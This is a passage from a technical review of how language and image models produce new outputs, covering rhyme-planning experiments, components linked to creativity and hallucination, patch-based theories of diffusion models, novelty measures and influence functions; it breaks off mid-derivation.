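Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the line freely and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

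The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like a" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison.

The researchers then injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model wrote a new scene to fit the word, but the line did not rhyme with "light". One "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

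Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, their transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may not have planned.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is the stronger evidence of planning, because that word comes before the rhyme. But this is a single example, and only one word before the rhyme changed. The researchers also made the swap at every word position, so the result doesn't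 show where the model held the plan.

### Where other models keep the rhyme

Several groups have since looked for the same behaviour in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. The probes worked better in larger models, and the signal was clear in the largest model of each of three families. Ma and Rui then tested whether the model used this activity by replacing it with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made a similar replacement in much smaller models.

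| Model | Effect of changing the activity at the line break |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% of lines ended in the injected word |
| Gemma-3-27B | Up to 63% of lines took the new rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Almost no lines took the new rhyme |
| Open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the change |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Haiku experiment injected a particular word and the others transferred a rhyme. The figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of poems, with 20 samples each. Still, the contrast is large, and model size alone doesn't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as big as Gemma. This is another case in which a probe could read information that the model did not use.

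In a separate test, Jacopin steered the small models towards a new rhyme word at the line break and let them write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line and the rhyme did not change. The intervention was strong enough to change the text, but the models wrote the word immediately instead of building the line towards it. Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku finding extends but does not refute it.

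In the large Qwen and Llama models, Ma and Rui could change the rhyme by replacing the activity at the last word of the first line. That doesn't show planning, because a model with no plan could attend to that word when it generated the rhyme.

The attribution graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggest that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters do little planning when they start the second line of a rhyming couplet. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings forward features for the sound it ends on. The larger models show hints of shorter plans, such as a "say night" feature that becomes active just before the phrase "in the night".

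### Does the plan shape the line?

Researchers distinguish two parts of planning. In forward planning, something the model represents early causes it to write a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. A model that writes "morning" because it plans to write "light" later is doing both.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested for both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected lines from ten families of rhymes and averaged the model's activity at the end of the lines in each family. The difference between two averages gave a steering direction, for example from "-ing" to "-ight":

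$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activity for a family, and 1.5 sets the steering strength. Adding $s$ at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's results.

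Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. Nothing in the remaining text showed that it came from a poem. The models still produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. The middle of the line must therefore have made a word with that rhyme more likely.

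*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reaches a more sceptical conclusion about Qwen-3. Steering made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But when the researchers removed the last word and kept steering, the models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line.

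Both results could be right, because the tests were different. Maar and colleagues tested whether the words of a line suggest its rhyme on their own. In the Qwen-3 test, steering was already pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden a modest effect of the words. The evidence for some backward planning in open models is reasonably good, but it doesn't show that they compose whole lines around a chosen word, as Haiku seems to.

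Maar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B. In four couplets, they ran the model without steering but set the activity of two attention heads to what it would have been with steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads attend to the end of the first line and carry information about its rhyme forward, and later feedforward blocks turn that information into particular words. When the model was answering questions, these heads contributed little and a different head seemed important.

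Rhyme may be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search in small models for groups of features like those for rhymes, but for types of computer code and for cooking. Neither topic had the distinct features that rhymes have, perhaps because poems and nursery rhymes are so common online. The models may still plan a recipe or a program, but this method would not find the plan.

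### Parts of a model that affect creative writing

The experiments on verse identify a particular word, such as "rabbit", and some of its effects on the line. Studies of originality in longer texts mostly start with a score for the whole text and look for parts of the model that raise or lower it.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, studied two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ablated one component at a time, either an attention head or a quarter of a feedforward block. (Ablating a whole block damaged the text too much.) Instead of deleting a component's output, they replaced it with its average:

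$$a_c(x) \leftarrow \bar{a}_c$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is what component $c$ adds to the residual stream for input $x$, and $\bar{a}_c$ is its average over many inputs. The component still adds this average, but its contribution no longer depends on $x$.

The models wrote stories for two tests. In the first, they wrote a story of at most five sentences using three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and a formula scored how surprising it was. In the second, they revised a story to satisfy 7 to 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judged its creativity. Glazer and colleagues ranked the models' components by how much the scores fell without them, combined the two rankings, and kept the top ten components for each model.

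They then ablated these components while the models answered 2,000 factual questions from each of two standard sets. Several ablations improved accuracy clearly more than ablating almost any of 200 randomly chosen components did. With one attention head ablated, for example, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. The model had evidently stored the right answer, and the head had contributed to the wrong one. Glazer and colleagues report only the components whose ablation improved accuracy more than the random ablations did, so the result doesn't establish that every component that supports storytelling also interferes with recall.

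They also steered the models. The steering direction was the difference between the models' average activity for stories written to a creative prompt and for stories written to a plain one. They averaged the activity over all the tokens in each response because creativity is a property of the whole response.

| | Strongest steering away from creativity | No steering | Strongest steering towards creativity |
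|---|---|---|---|
| One model: factual accuracy | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| One model: surprise score | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| The other: factual accuracy | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| The other: surprise score | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.057 |

Glazer and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. The figures support this interpretation better for steering away from creativity, which clearly lowered the surprise scores. Steering towards creativity raised them only slightly, and not steadily, while accuracy fell a good deal.

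### Changing the weights

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, altered the weights themselves in six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They ran each model on prompts such as "Surprise me" and on others such as "Be precise", and scored every weight's importance for each set:

$$S_{ij} = \sum |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert$$

A weight $W_{ij}$ scores highly if it is large and its input $x_j$ is strongly active, with the score summed over all the tokens in the prompts. The researchers picked the weights that ranked near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others and multiplied them by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

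On a test that asks for ten unrelated nouns, the change in weights raised the models' scores by up to 14 percentile points on a scale based on human results. Ordinary steering did almost as well on that test, but its benefits did not carry over reliably to inventing uses for objects or challenges for a game show. The change in weights also improved results on these tasks. Human raters scored the unusual uses an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise. The study used 720 raters in all.

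Factual recall declined here too, with accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam falling by about three percentage points. Sparing the weights that seemed important for the exam made the drop slightly larger. Results from two quite different methods therefore suggest that creative output and factual recall depend on overlapping parts of a model.

Neither method explains how the model put a particular story together. Suppose ablating a head makes the petrol story more predictable. The head may retrieve unusual associations, or it may carry the prompt's instruction not to write about filling up a vehicle. The score would fall in both cases, and it wouldn't show which memories the model combined or how it combined them.

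The effect was also hard to trace to a single layer. On the test with unrelated nouns, Schapiro and colleagues recovered at most 72% of the improvement by changing one layer, and on average they had to change the last half of the network to recover all of it.

### Original or merely odd

Much depends on what the scores measure. The surprise score in Glazer and colleagues' study adds up the changes in meaning from each sentence to the next:

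$$\text{Sur} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} |D(F_i) - D(F_{i-1})|$$

The story has $n$ sentences, and $D(F_i)$ is another model's representation of the meaning of sentence $i$. A story that jumps between unrelated subjects would score well, while one with a brilliant premise that unfolds smoothly might score badly. Glazer and colleagues accept that the score captures a story's twists rather than the novelty of its subject, and they cite earlier work in which it correlated well with experts' judgements of creativity. But that work used ordinary stories, and the correlation may not hold when an intervention pushes a model towards abrupt changes of subject.

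GPT-4's judgements could in principle reflect more than abruptness, since it is given the whole story. But a ranking based on them shows only which components affect those judgements, and Glazer and colleagues did not test their altered stories on human readers.

Schapiro and colleagues' human ratings are more informative because they separate originality from usefulness, and usefulness fell as originality and surprise rose. One of the highest-rated ideas from an altered model was to hollow out a book's pages and turn it into a giant marimba. Raters found it highly original and surprising, but less useful than average. Even before the weights were changed, uses rated more original tended to be rated less useful ($r = -0.49$), and the negative correlation was stronger for surprise ($r = -0.64$). On a measure that combined all three ratings, the altered models scored 15% higher, but the difference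 was not statistically significant.

Changing the weights made the models' ideas more surprising, but the study doesn't show that it made them more creative in Boden's sense, which also requires ideas to be valuable.

It is also uncertain whether the ideas were new, because none of these measures compares a text with the model's training data. A model that copied a strange story word for word would get the same surprise score as one that invented it, and human raters would notice the copying only if they knew the original.

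## Image generators, where new outputs can be predicted from the training set

Researchers have the whole training set for small image generators, so they can check whether a picture is new. For some of these models, they can also calculate the new picture in advance from the training images, which nobody can do for a language model's story.

### How diffusion models work

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix each training image with random noise:

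$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ runs from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The model receives the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the original. Training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the original.

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise. It guesses the clean image, moves the noisy one a little towards that guess, and repeats. Most of the tests below use a version that adds no further randomness, so the starting noise determines the picture.

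### Why perfect training would only produce copies

Suppose a model did this task perfectly for a finite training set. Any training image could lie behind the noise, but some fit the noisy image better than others. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the training images $x^{(i)}$, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_i w_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

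At first many training images have similar weights, so the guess is a blur. As the noise falls, small differences in fit matter more. The picture moves towards the training image that fits best, which raises that image's weight and pulls the picture even closer. Eventually one image has nearly all the weight, and the model outputs a copy of it.

A perfectly trained model would therefore produce nothing new. Real diffusion models sometimes copy training images, but they also produce many images that are far from any of them, so they must depart from the ideal solution in a way that lets them produce new images.

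### Building a picture from patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, first posted in December 2024, offer an explanation of how convolutional networks produce new images. These networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, which makes them local and equivariant. Locality means that the network's guess for a pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Equivariance means that the network applies the same rule at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

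Both properties prevent the network from reaching the ideal solution. With equivariance alone, the best possible network could only produce training images shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, different parts of a picture could come from different training images, but a patch in the top left corner would have to come from the top left corner of one of them. With both, the best guess for the pixel at position $p$ is:

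$$\hat{x}(x_t)_p = \sum_{\varphi} w_\varphi\, \varphi_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_\varphi \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert (x_t)_{\Omega_p} - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\varphi\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The sum now covers every patch $\varphi$ from every position in every training image, and $\varphi_{\text{centre}}$ is the patch's centre pixel. The weight depends on how well $\varphi$ fits the patch of the noisy image around $p$, written $(x_t)_{\Omega_p}$. The arithmetic is the same as before, but each pixel has its own set of weights, so distant parts of the picture can copy different training images.

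For example, a training set might contain two images with four pixels each, one all black ($-1$) and one all white ($+1$), and the starting noise might be $(0.9, -0.3, 0.4, -0.2)$. The ideal model compares the whole image with both training images. The four noise values add up to 0.8, so the noise is slightly closer to white, every pixel turns white, and the output is a copy of a training image. With patches of one pixel, each pixel depends only on its own starting value, so the output is white, black, white, black. This model has $2^4 = 16$ possible outputs, and 14 of them are not in the training set.

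Larger patches make the output somewhat more orderly. With the same two training colours and patches of 3 by 3 pixels, a pixel can be black only if most of the square around it is black. More generally, Kamb and Ganguli prove that each pixel in a finished picture equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call such a picture a locally consistent patch mosaic.

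### Comparing the formula with trained networks

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures pixel by pixel. They used two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, and 100 noise inputs for each test. An $r^2$ of 1 is a perfect match:

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net | Memorising formula, on ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
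| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

These figures are medians. The formula predicted individual new pictures, including their mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes draw trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula drew the same ones. It also explains the extra legs and sleeves. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

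The formula depends on the trained network as well as the training images, because Kamb and Ganguli had to choose the patch size for each stage by comparing the formula with the network. The best sizes were large at the start, when the broad layout forms, and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels by the end. The number of steps also affected the match. The figures above are for networks run for 150 steps and the formula run for 20. When both ran for 20, the median for the ResNet on CIFAR10 fell to 0.90, and nobody has explained the difference.

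The ResNet's design also partly explains why the formula matches it closely. At any one step, a pixel in the ResNet can depend on at most a 17-by-17 square of a 32-by-32 image. The U-Net can use the whole image, and on faces it apparently did so to locate each pixel, since eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the photographs. Dropping equivariance from the formula raised its match with the U-Net on faces from 0.85 to 0.90.

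Attention layers depart further from the theory because they connect distant parts of the image directly. For a U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10, the median match between the theory's predictions and the network's outputs was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorising formula. In the largest group of pictures, the theory's formula produced a rough patchwork, while the network produced a recognisable object in the same place, with a smoother background. The formula does not explain how the network turns the patchwork into an object.

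*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) may extend this work to diffusion transformers, which rely on attention throughout. It proposes that attention selects and summarises the relevant context, and the feedforward blocks then predict the clean patch from learned keys and values. This resembles the view that feedforward blocks in language models act as a memory.

### Does locality come from the network or from the pictures?

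*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* independently developed a similar patch-based account. Since then, the main dispute has been over where locality comes from.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that these models rely on nearby pixels because of their training images. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so nearby pixels are the most useful ones for removing noise. A diffusion transformer's architecture does not favour nearby pixels, but when they trained one on CIFAR10, its predictions depended on much the same neighbourhoods as a U-Net's.

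The researchers then added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR10 picture, which made the pixels along the W vary together, and trained a new U-Net on the changed pictures. The pixels that affected its predictions now formed a W, including some that were far apart. A convolutional network can evidently learn to use distant pixels when those pixels vary together in the training set.

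Their account starts from the Wiener filter, a classical method for removing noise. It treats the noisy image as a sum of patterns in which the training images vary, such as overall brightness. Leaving out some rescaling, it keeps this fraction of pattern $i$:

$$k_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i + s_t}$$

Here $v_i$ is the training images' variance along that pattern, and $s_t$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, the filter keeps 90% of a pattern with a variance of 9, but only 9% of a pattern with a variance of 0.1. Lukoianov and colleagues used this filter to calculate which pixels should matter for each guess. They then used those regions in a patch formula, replacing squares that had been fitted to a trained network.

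Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, later retested these formulas on other networks. They also improved one by letting some pixels in a patch count more than others and by adding synthetic images to the training set. Both groups included a second trained network as a benchmark. The results for CIFAR10 were:

| Method of prediction | $r^2$, Lukoianov and colleagues | $r^2$, Niedoba and colleagues |
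|---|---|---|
| Memorising formula | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' best formula | – | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The patch formula does much worse here than in the original tests. Lukoianov and colleagues had removed the attention layers from their U-Net, so attention cannot explain the 0.30. The difference may come from normalisation layers, which can pass information across the whole picture. Standard networks normally include these layers, but Kamb and Ganguli left them out. The high figures came from networks that closely fit the theory's assumptions.

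In the last row, a second network predicts the first one's pictures far better than any formula does, so the networks must share some regularity that the formulas don't capture. Niedoba and colleagues call the gap substantial. Their best formula's success also comes partly from trained networks, since they tuned it to imitate one and took the synthetic images from a diffusion model.

### Different networks, the same thousand faces

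*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) argues that neither locality nor the statistics of the data is enough to predict a model's new outputs. Levine and Weiss trained five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and started them from the same noise. The standard version produced fairly realistic new faces. A version with an extra pooling layer, which widens the area that each pixel can depend on, mostly copied the training images, while one with one fewer pooling layer produced badly distorted faces. A version with fewer channels, and so less capacity, produced blurred faces. The fifth treated opposite edges of the picture as adjacent and placed the parts of a face without regard to where they belong.

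All five versions had the same training data, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences. Three of them, the standard version and the last two, could also use the same area of the image, so the size of that area can't explain all of the differences either.

This counts more against some parts of the patch theory than others. The theory implies that a network will copy when the patch is as large as the picture. It also allows for the edges, because a blank border reveals a pixel's position. Kamb and Ganguli had already found that removing this clue made digits look more like textures. The blurred faces are harder to explain because nothing in the formula represents a network's capacity. But Levine and Weiss compared the faces by eye and did not measure how well the formula predicts them.

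They also prove that a network's design determines which properties of the training set can affect its outputs. If a network can only apply a linear filter, its pictures depend only on the average training image and how the pixels vary together. Two very different training sets with the same average and the same pixel variation would therefore produce the same pictures. To illustrate this, they trained one linear model on faces and a second only on the first model's outputs. The two models produced nearly identical pictures.

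### Joining concepts named in a prompt

The patch theory covers models that receive at most a broad category, such as "dog". Text-to-image models also have to combine the concepts in a prompt, which is closer to what a language model does with stored facts.

Some combinations are much easier for image generators than others. *Redefining &lt;Creative&gt; in Dictionary* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) noted that diffusion models could readily draw a blue banana but struggled to blend a lettuce with a mantis, often drawing two separate objects instead. More recent models make related mistakes. When *SEDGE* (2026) tested several on "a peacock eating ice cream", typical errors included a peacock that only touched the ice cream. As with language models, outsiders rarely know whether such a combination was in the training data.

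Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, therefore used a controlled task. The training pictures each contained one to three simple objects, and the models had to draw more objects than that at specified locations. Bradley's idea extends locality to the instructions. A picture is easy to compose if each instruction controls its own region:

$$p(x \mid c_1,\dots,c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}}) \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j} \mid c_j)$$

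Here $c_j$ is an instruction such as "an object here", $M_j$ is the region it controls, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the background. The regions must not overlap. Bradley proves that pictures have this structure exactly when the ideal guess for each pixel depends only on its own region and that region's instruction. A model that learns this rule can draw six objects by applying it six times.

Whether a model learned the rule depended on how it received the instructions. A model given a grid laid over the picture, with a mark wherever an object should go, could draw up to seven objects. A model given the same locations as a list of coordinates could draw at most three. Measurements showed that only the grid model's guesses depended mainly on nearby instructions. Bradley then changed the list model's design so that each pixel could use only nearby pixels and instructions, and it could draw nine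 objects. This intervention is good evidence that locality causes the improvement.

Most prompts do not divide a picture into regions. The word "watercolour", for example, affects every pixel. In SDXL, a widely used open text-to-image model, Bradley found that each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, but that different pixels did not depend on different parts of the prompt. Bradley did find some evidence of this separation in the model's internal features, where style and content could each have their own directions.

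Training data also affects how well image generators produce new combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models from scratch on simple shapes and left out some combinations, such as a particular colour with a particular shape. Models trained on many combinations with few examples of each did better on the missing ones than models trained on few combinations with many examples of each. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also reports that models fail more often as researchers withhold more combinations. These results resemble the finding that language models learn to combine invented facts sooner when training contains more combinations per fact, but not when it only contains more data.

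A model that can combine familiar values may still fail to go beyond them. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, it drew unseen sizes within that range correctly 97% of the time. It drew sizes outside the range correctly 52% of the time, and was reliable only up to a radius of 24 pixels. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help.

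### How much of this applies to language models

For a small convolutional network, the patch theory provides all three parts of an explanation. The stored items are patches. The operation is a weighted average at each position, repeated as the noise falls. The sources are the training images that contain the patches. No experiment on a language model has come close to explaining an output this fully. The Dallas graph, for example, suggests how Haiku combined two facts but not which documents it learned either fact from.

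However, the formula describes the network's outputs, and Kamb and Ganguli derived it without tracing the computation inside. The network may not store anything like a collection of patches. The Wiener filter contains no patches, only a summary of how pixels vary together, yet it predicts some networks' outputs better than the patch formula does. Accurate prediction therefore strongly supports an explanation but doesn't show that the network works that way.

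The training photographs that the formula identifies as sources may also have had little effect on the picture. Niedoba and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks trained on entirely separate parts of a dataset produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. A patch in such a picture might match a photograph that one of the networks had never received. The formula would identify a photograph as the source even if removing it from the training set would barely change the picture. Influence functions address a photograph's effect more directly, by estimating what would change if one training example were given more or less weight.

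The patch theory is also hard to extend to language, because short stretches of text can't take the place of patches. The last line of a limerick has to rhyme with the first, and the two facts behind "radon" may never appear in the same passage. The theory is weakest on attention, which is central to how language models make these connections.

Words also can't blend as colours do. The average of two shades of grey is another shade of grey, but there is no word halfway between "Paris" and "Tokyo". Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, adapted the theory to data made of separate symbols by giving each training patch a weight that depends on how many symbols differ:

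$$w_\varphi \propto e^{-\beta_t\, d(\varphi,\, x_t)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of mismatches, and $\beta_t$ grows as the noise falls, so close matches come to dominate. The tests used only images, reduced to between two and eight colours. On CIFAR10 with eight colours, the formula and the trained network agreed on the most likely colour 92% of the time for 3 by 3 pixel patches and 82% of the time for 7 by 7 patches.

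Bechara and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of possible patches. With eight colours, there are about 134 million patches of 3 by 3 pixels and about $10^{44}$ of 7 by 7, so only a few of the larger ones have a close match in the training set. The numbers grow even faster in language, where GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion sequences of just three tokens.

The formula also had to change for masked diffusion, a method some language models use, in which the model fills in hidden symbols. The exact version uses only training patches that match all the visible symbols, so it gives no answer when there are none, whereas trained networks still produce one. Bechara and colleagues came closer to the networks' outputs by allowing partial matches, but they had to fit the strictness of the matching to each trained network.

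## Tracing a new output back to training data

Before tracing an apparently new output to its sources, researchers have to check that it is new. This is harder for a large language model than for a small image generator, because the training data contains trillions of tokens and few developers publish it. Even for a fully open model, the answer depends on whether "new" refers to the wording, the meaning or the idea.

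### Searching for the same words

The usual measure splits an output into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, and counts how many never occur in the training data. Gibberish does very well on this count. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore combines the unseen share, $o$, with a quality rating, $q$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

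This average, the harmonic mean, is low if either number is low. Text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match for a phrase, it looks up where the phrase would fall in this list and checks the entries on either side. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

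OLMoTrace discards any match that lies inside a longer one, favours long matches with rare words, and displays up to ten documents for each match. It matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a story OLMo wrote in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits. It also found that one step in OLMo's correct solution to a competition mathematics problem, calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the training data.

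These matches show that the model could have copied the text, but not that it did. It could have learned the hobbit's phrase from another document or done the calculation itself. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and reports little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's reasoning before the decision and about 1% were in the decision itself. A decision is usually very short, though, so it would contain few matching tokens even if the model had copied it.

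Small changes in wording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In longer snippets, the new names broke the text into short fragments that many other programs shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

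### Comparing meanings

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They use another model to turn each passage into a vector, $\phi$, and measure how far an output $y$ is from the closest document $d$ in the training data:

$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d}\left(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a close paraphrase should have a cosine near 1 with its source. Davydov and colleagues searched all the training text of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. They divided each output's similarity to the training data by the typical similarity of human writing that was not in the data. A result of 1 means that the output is about as close to the training data as that human writing is.

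Correct answers to school mathematics problems were closer to the training data than correct answers to general questions, probably because there are fewer ways to write a valid solution. Models trained to follow instructions gave more novel answers than their base models.

A more novel answer may simply be a less accurate one. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 answered that it isn't harmful, which had a similarity score of 4.88. The instruction-trained version answered that gum can cause a blockage, which scored 0.51, making it the more novel answer. The study counted both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system.

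This kind of search can also miss a borrowed idea. If a model moved the plot of a fairy tale to a space station, the new story might be closer in meaning to other stories about space stations than to the fairy tale. The measure compares an output with only one document at a time, so a sentence linking Tesla's age to radon could count as fairly new even if the training data contained both facts many times.

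Unusual wording is a poor guide to creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 ratings from professional writers, who judged whether expressions in human and AI fiction were original and made sense in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual n-grams, the expression was not rated as creative in about 91% of ratings. One of these expressions was a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", from GPT-5. About a quarter of the creative expressions, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", were less unusual in wording than average.

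### Estimating the effect of one training example

Searching the training data for text that matches an output can miss documents that affected the output and turn up others that didn't. Researchers could measure a document's effect directly by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from the trained model instead.

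Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts example $z$. If researchers gave $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, the best weights would become:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)\right]$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. Writing $\bar{L}$ for the average loss:

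$$\nabla \bar{L}(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives the rate at which the weights move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step is to choose a score $f$ for the output, such as the log-probability of "radon", and multiply by how strongly $f$ depends on the weights:

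$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

In a model with one parameter, let $\nabla f = 2$, $H = 4$ and $\nabla L(z) = -1$. Because the loss gradient is negative, raising the parameter would reduce the loss on $z$, so giving $z$ extra weight increases the parameter. Moving the parameter also raises the loss over the whole training set, and the curvature $H$ limits the increase to $1/4$ per unit of extra weight. Since $f$ rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter, the influence is $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-1) = 0.5$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so with 1,000 training examples, $f$ would fall by about 0.0005.

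### Making the formula work for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. A method called K-FAC reduces this number by treating each layer as independent of the others and describing it with two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients that flow back to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with 2 million. EK-FAC is a more accurate version.

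Another problem is that developers usually stop training before a model reaches an exact minimum, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers therefore use a related matrix, $G$, and add a small constant, $\lambda$, along its diagonal:

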